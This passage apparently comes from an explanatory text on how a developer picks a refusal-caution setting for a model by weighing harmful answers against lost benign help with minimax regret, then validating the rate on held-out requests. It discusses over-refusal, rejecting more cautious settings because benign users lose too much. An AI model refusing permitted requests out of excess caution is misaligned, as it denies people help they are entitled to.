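| 4 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 1.8% | 4% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.5% | 10% | 1.76 | 1.97 |

A developer who trusts the 80% estimate would choose the neutral setting. One who can't rule out any share from 50% to 90%, and wants to limit the highest average regret, would choose a setting of 4. At more cautious settings, the model answers fewer harmful requests in full, but benign users lose so much that both developers would reject those settings. If the harm were valued at −40, a developer would have to recalculate the thresholds and regrets.

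The developer then has to test the chosen setting on a large set of requests that weren't used to choose it. If the model answers 10 of 200 harmful requests in full, the measured rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 9%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the developer has to test about 300 harmful requests without the model answering any in full. The developer should also report results separately by topic and user group.

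After release, follow-ups can narrow the estimated range for the share of requests that are benign, while the rule for choosing the setting stays the same. If the range narrows to between 75% and 85%, the neutral setting has the lowest worst-case average regret (0.40, compared with 0.48 for a setting of 4), and the extra caution is no longer needed.
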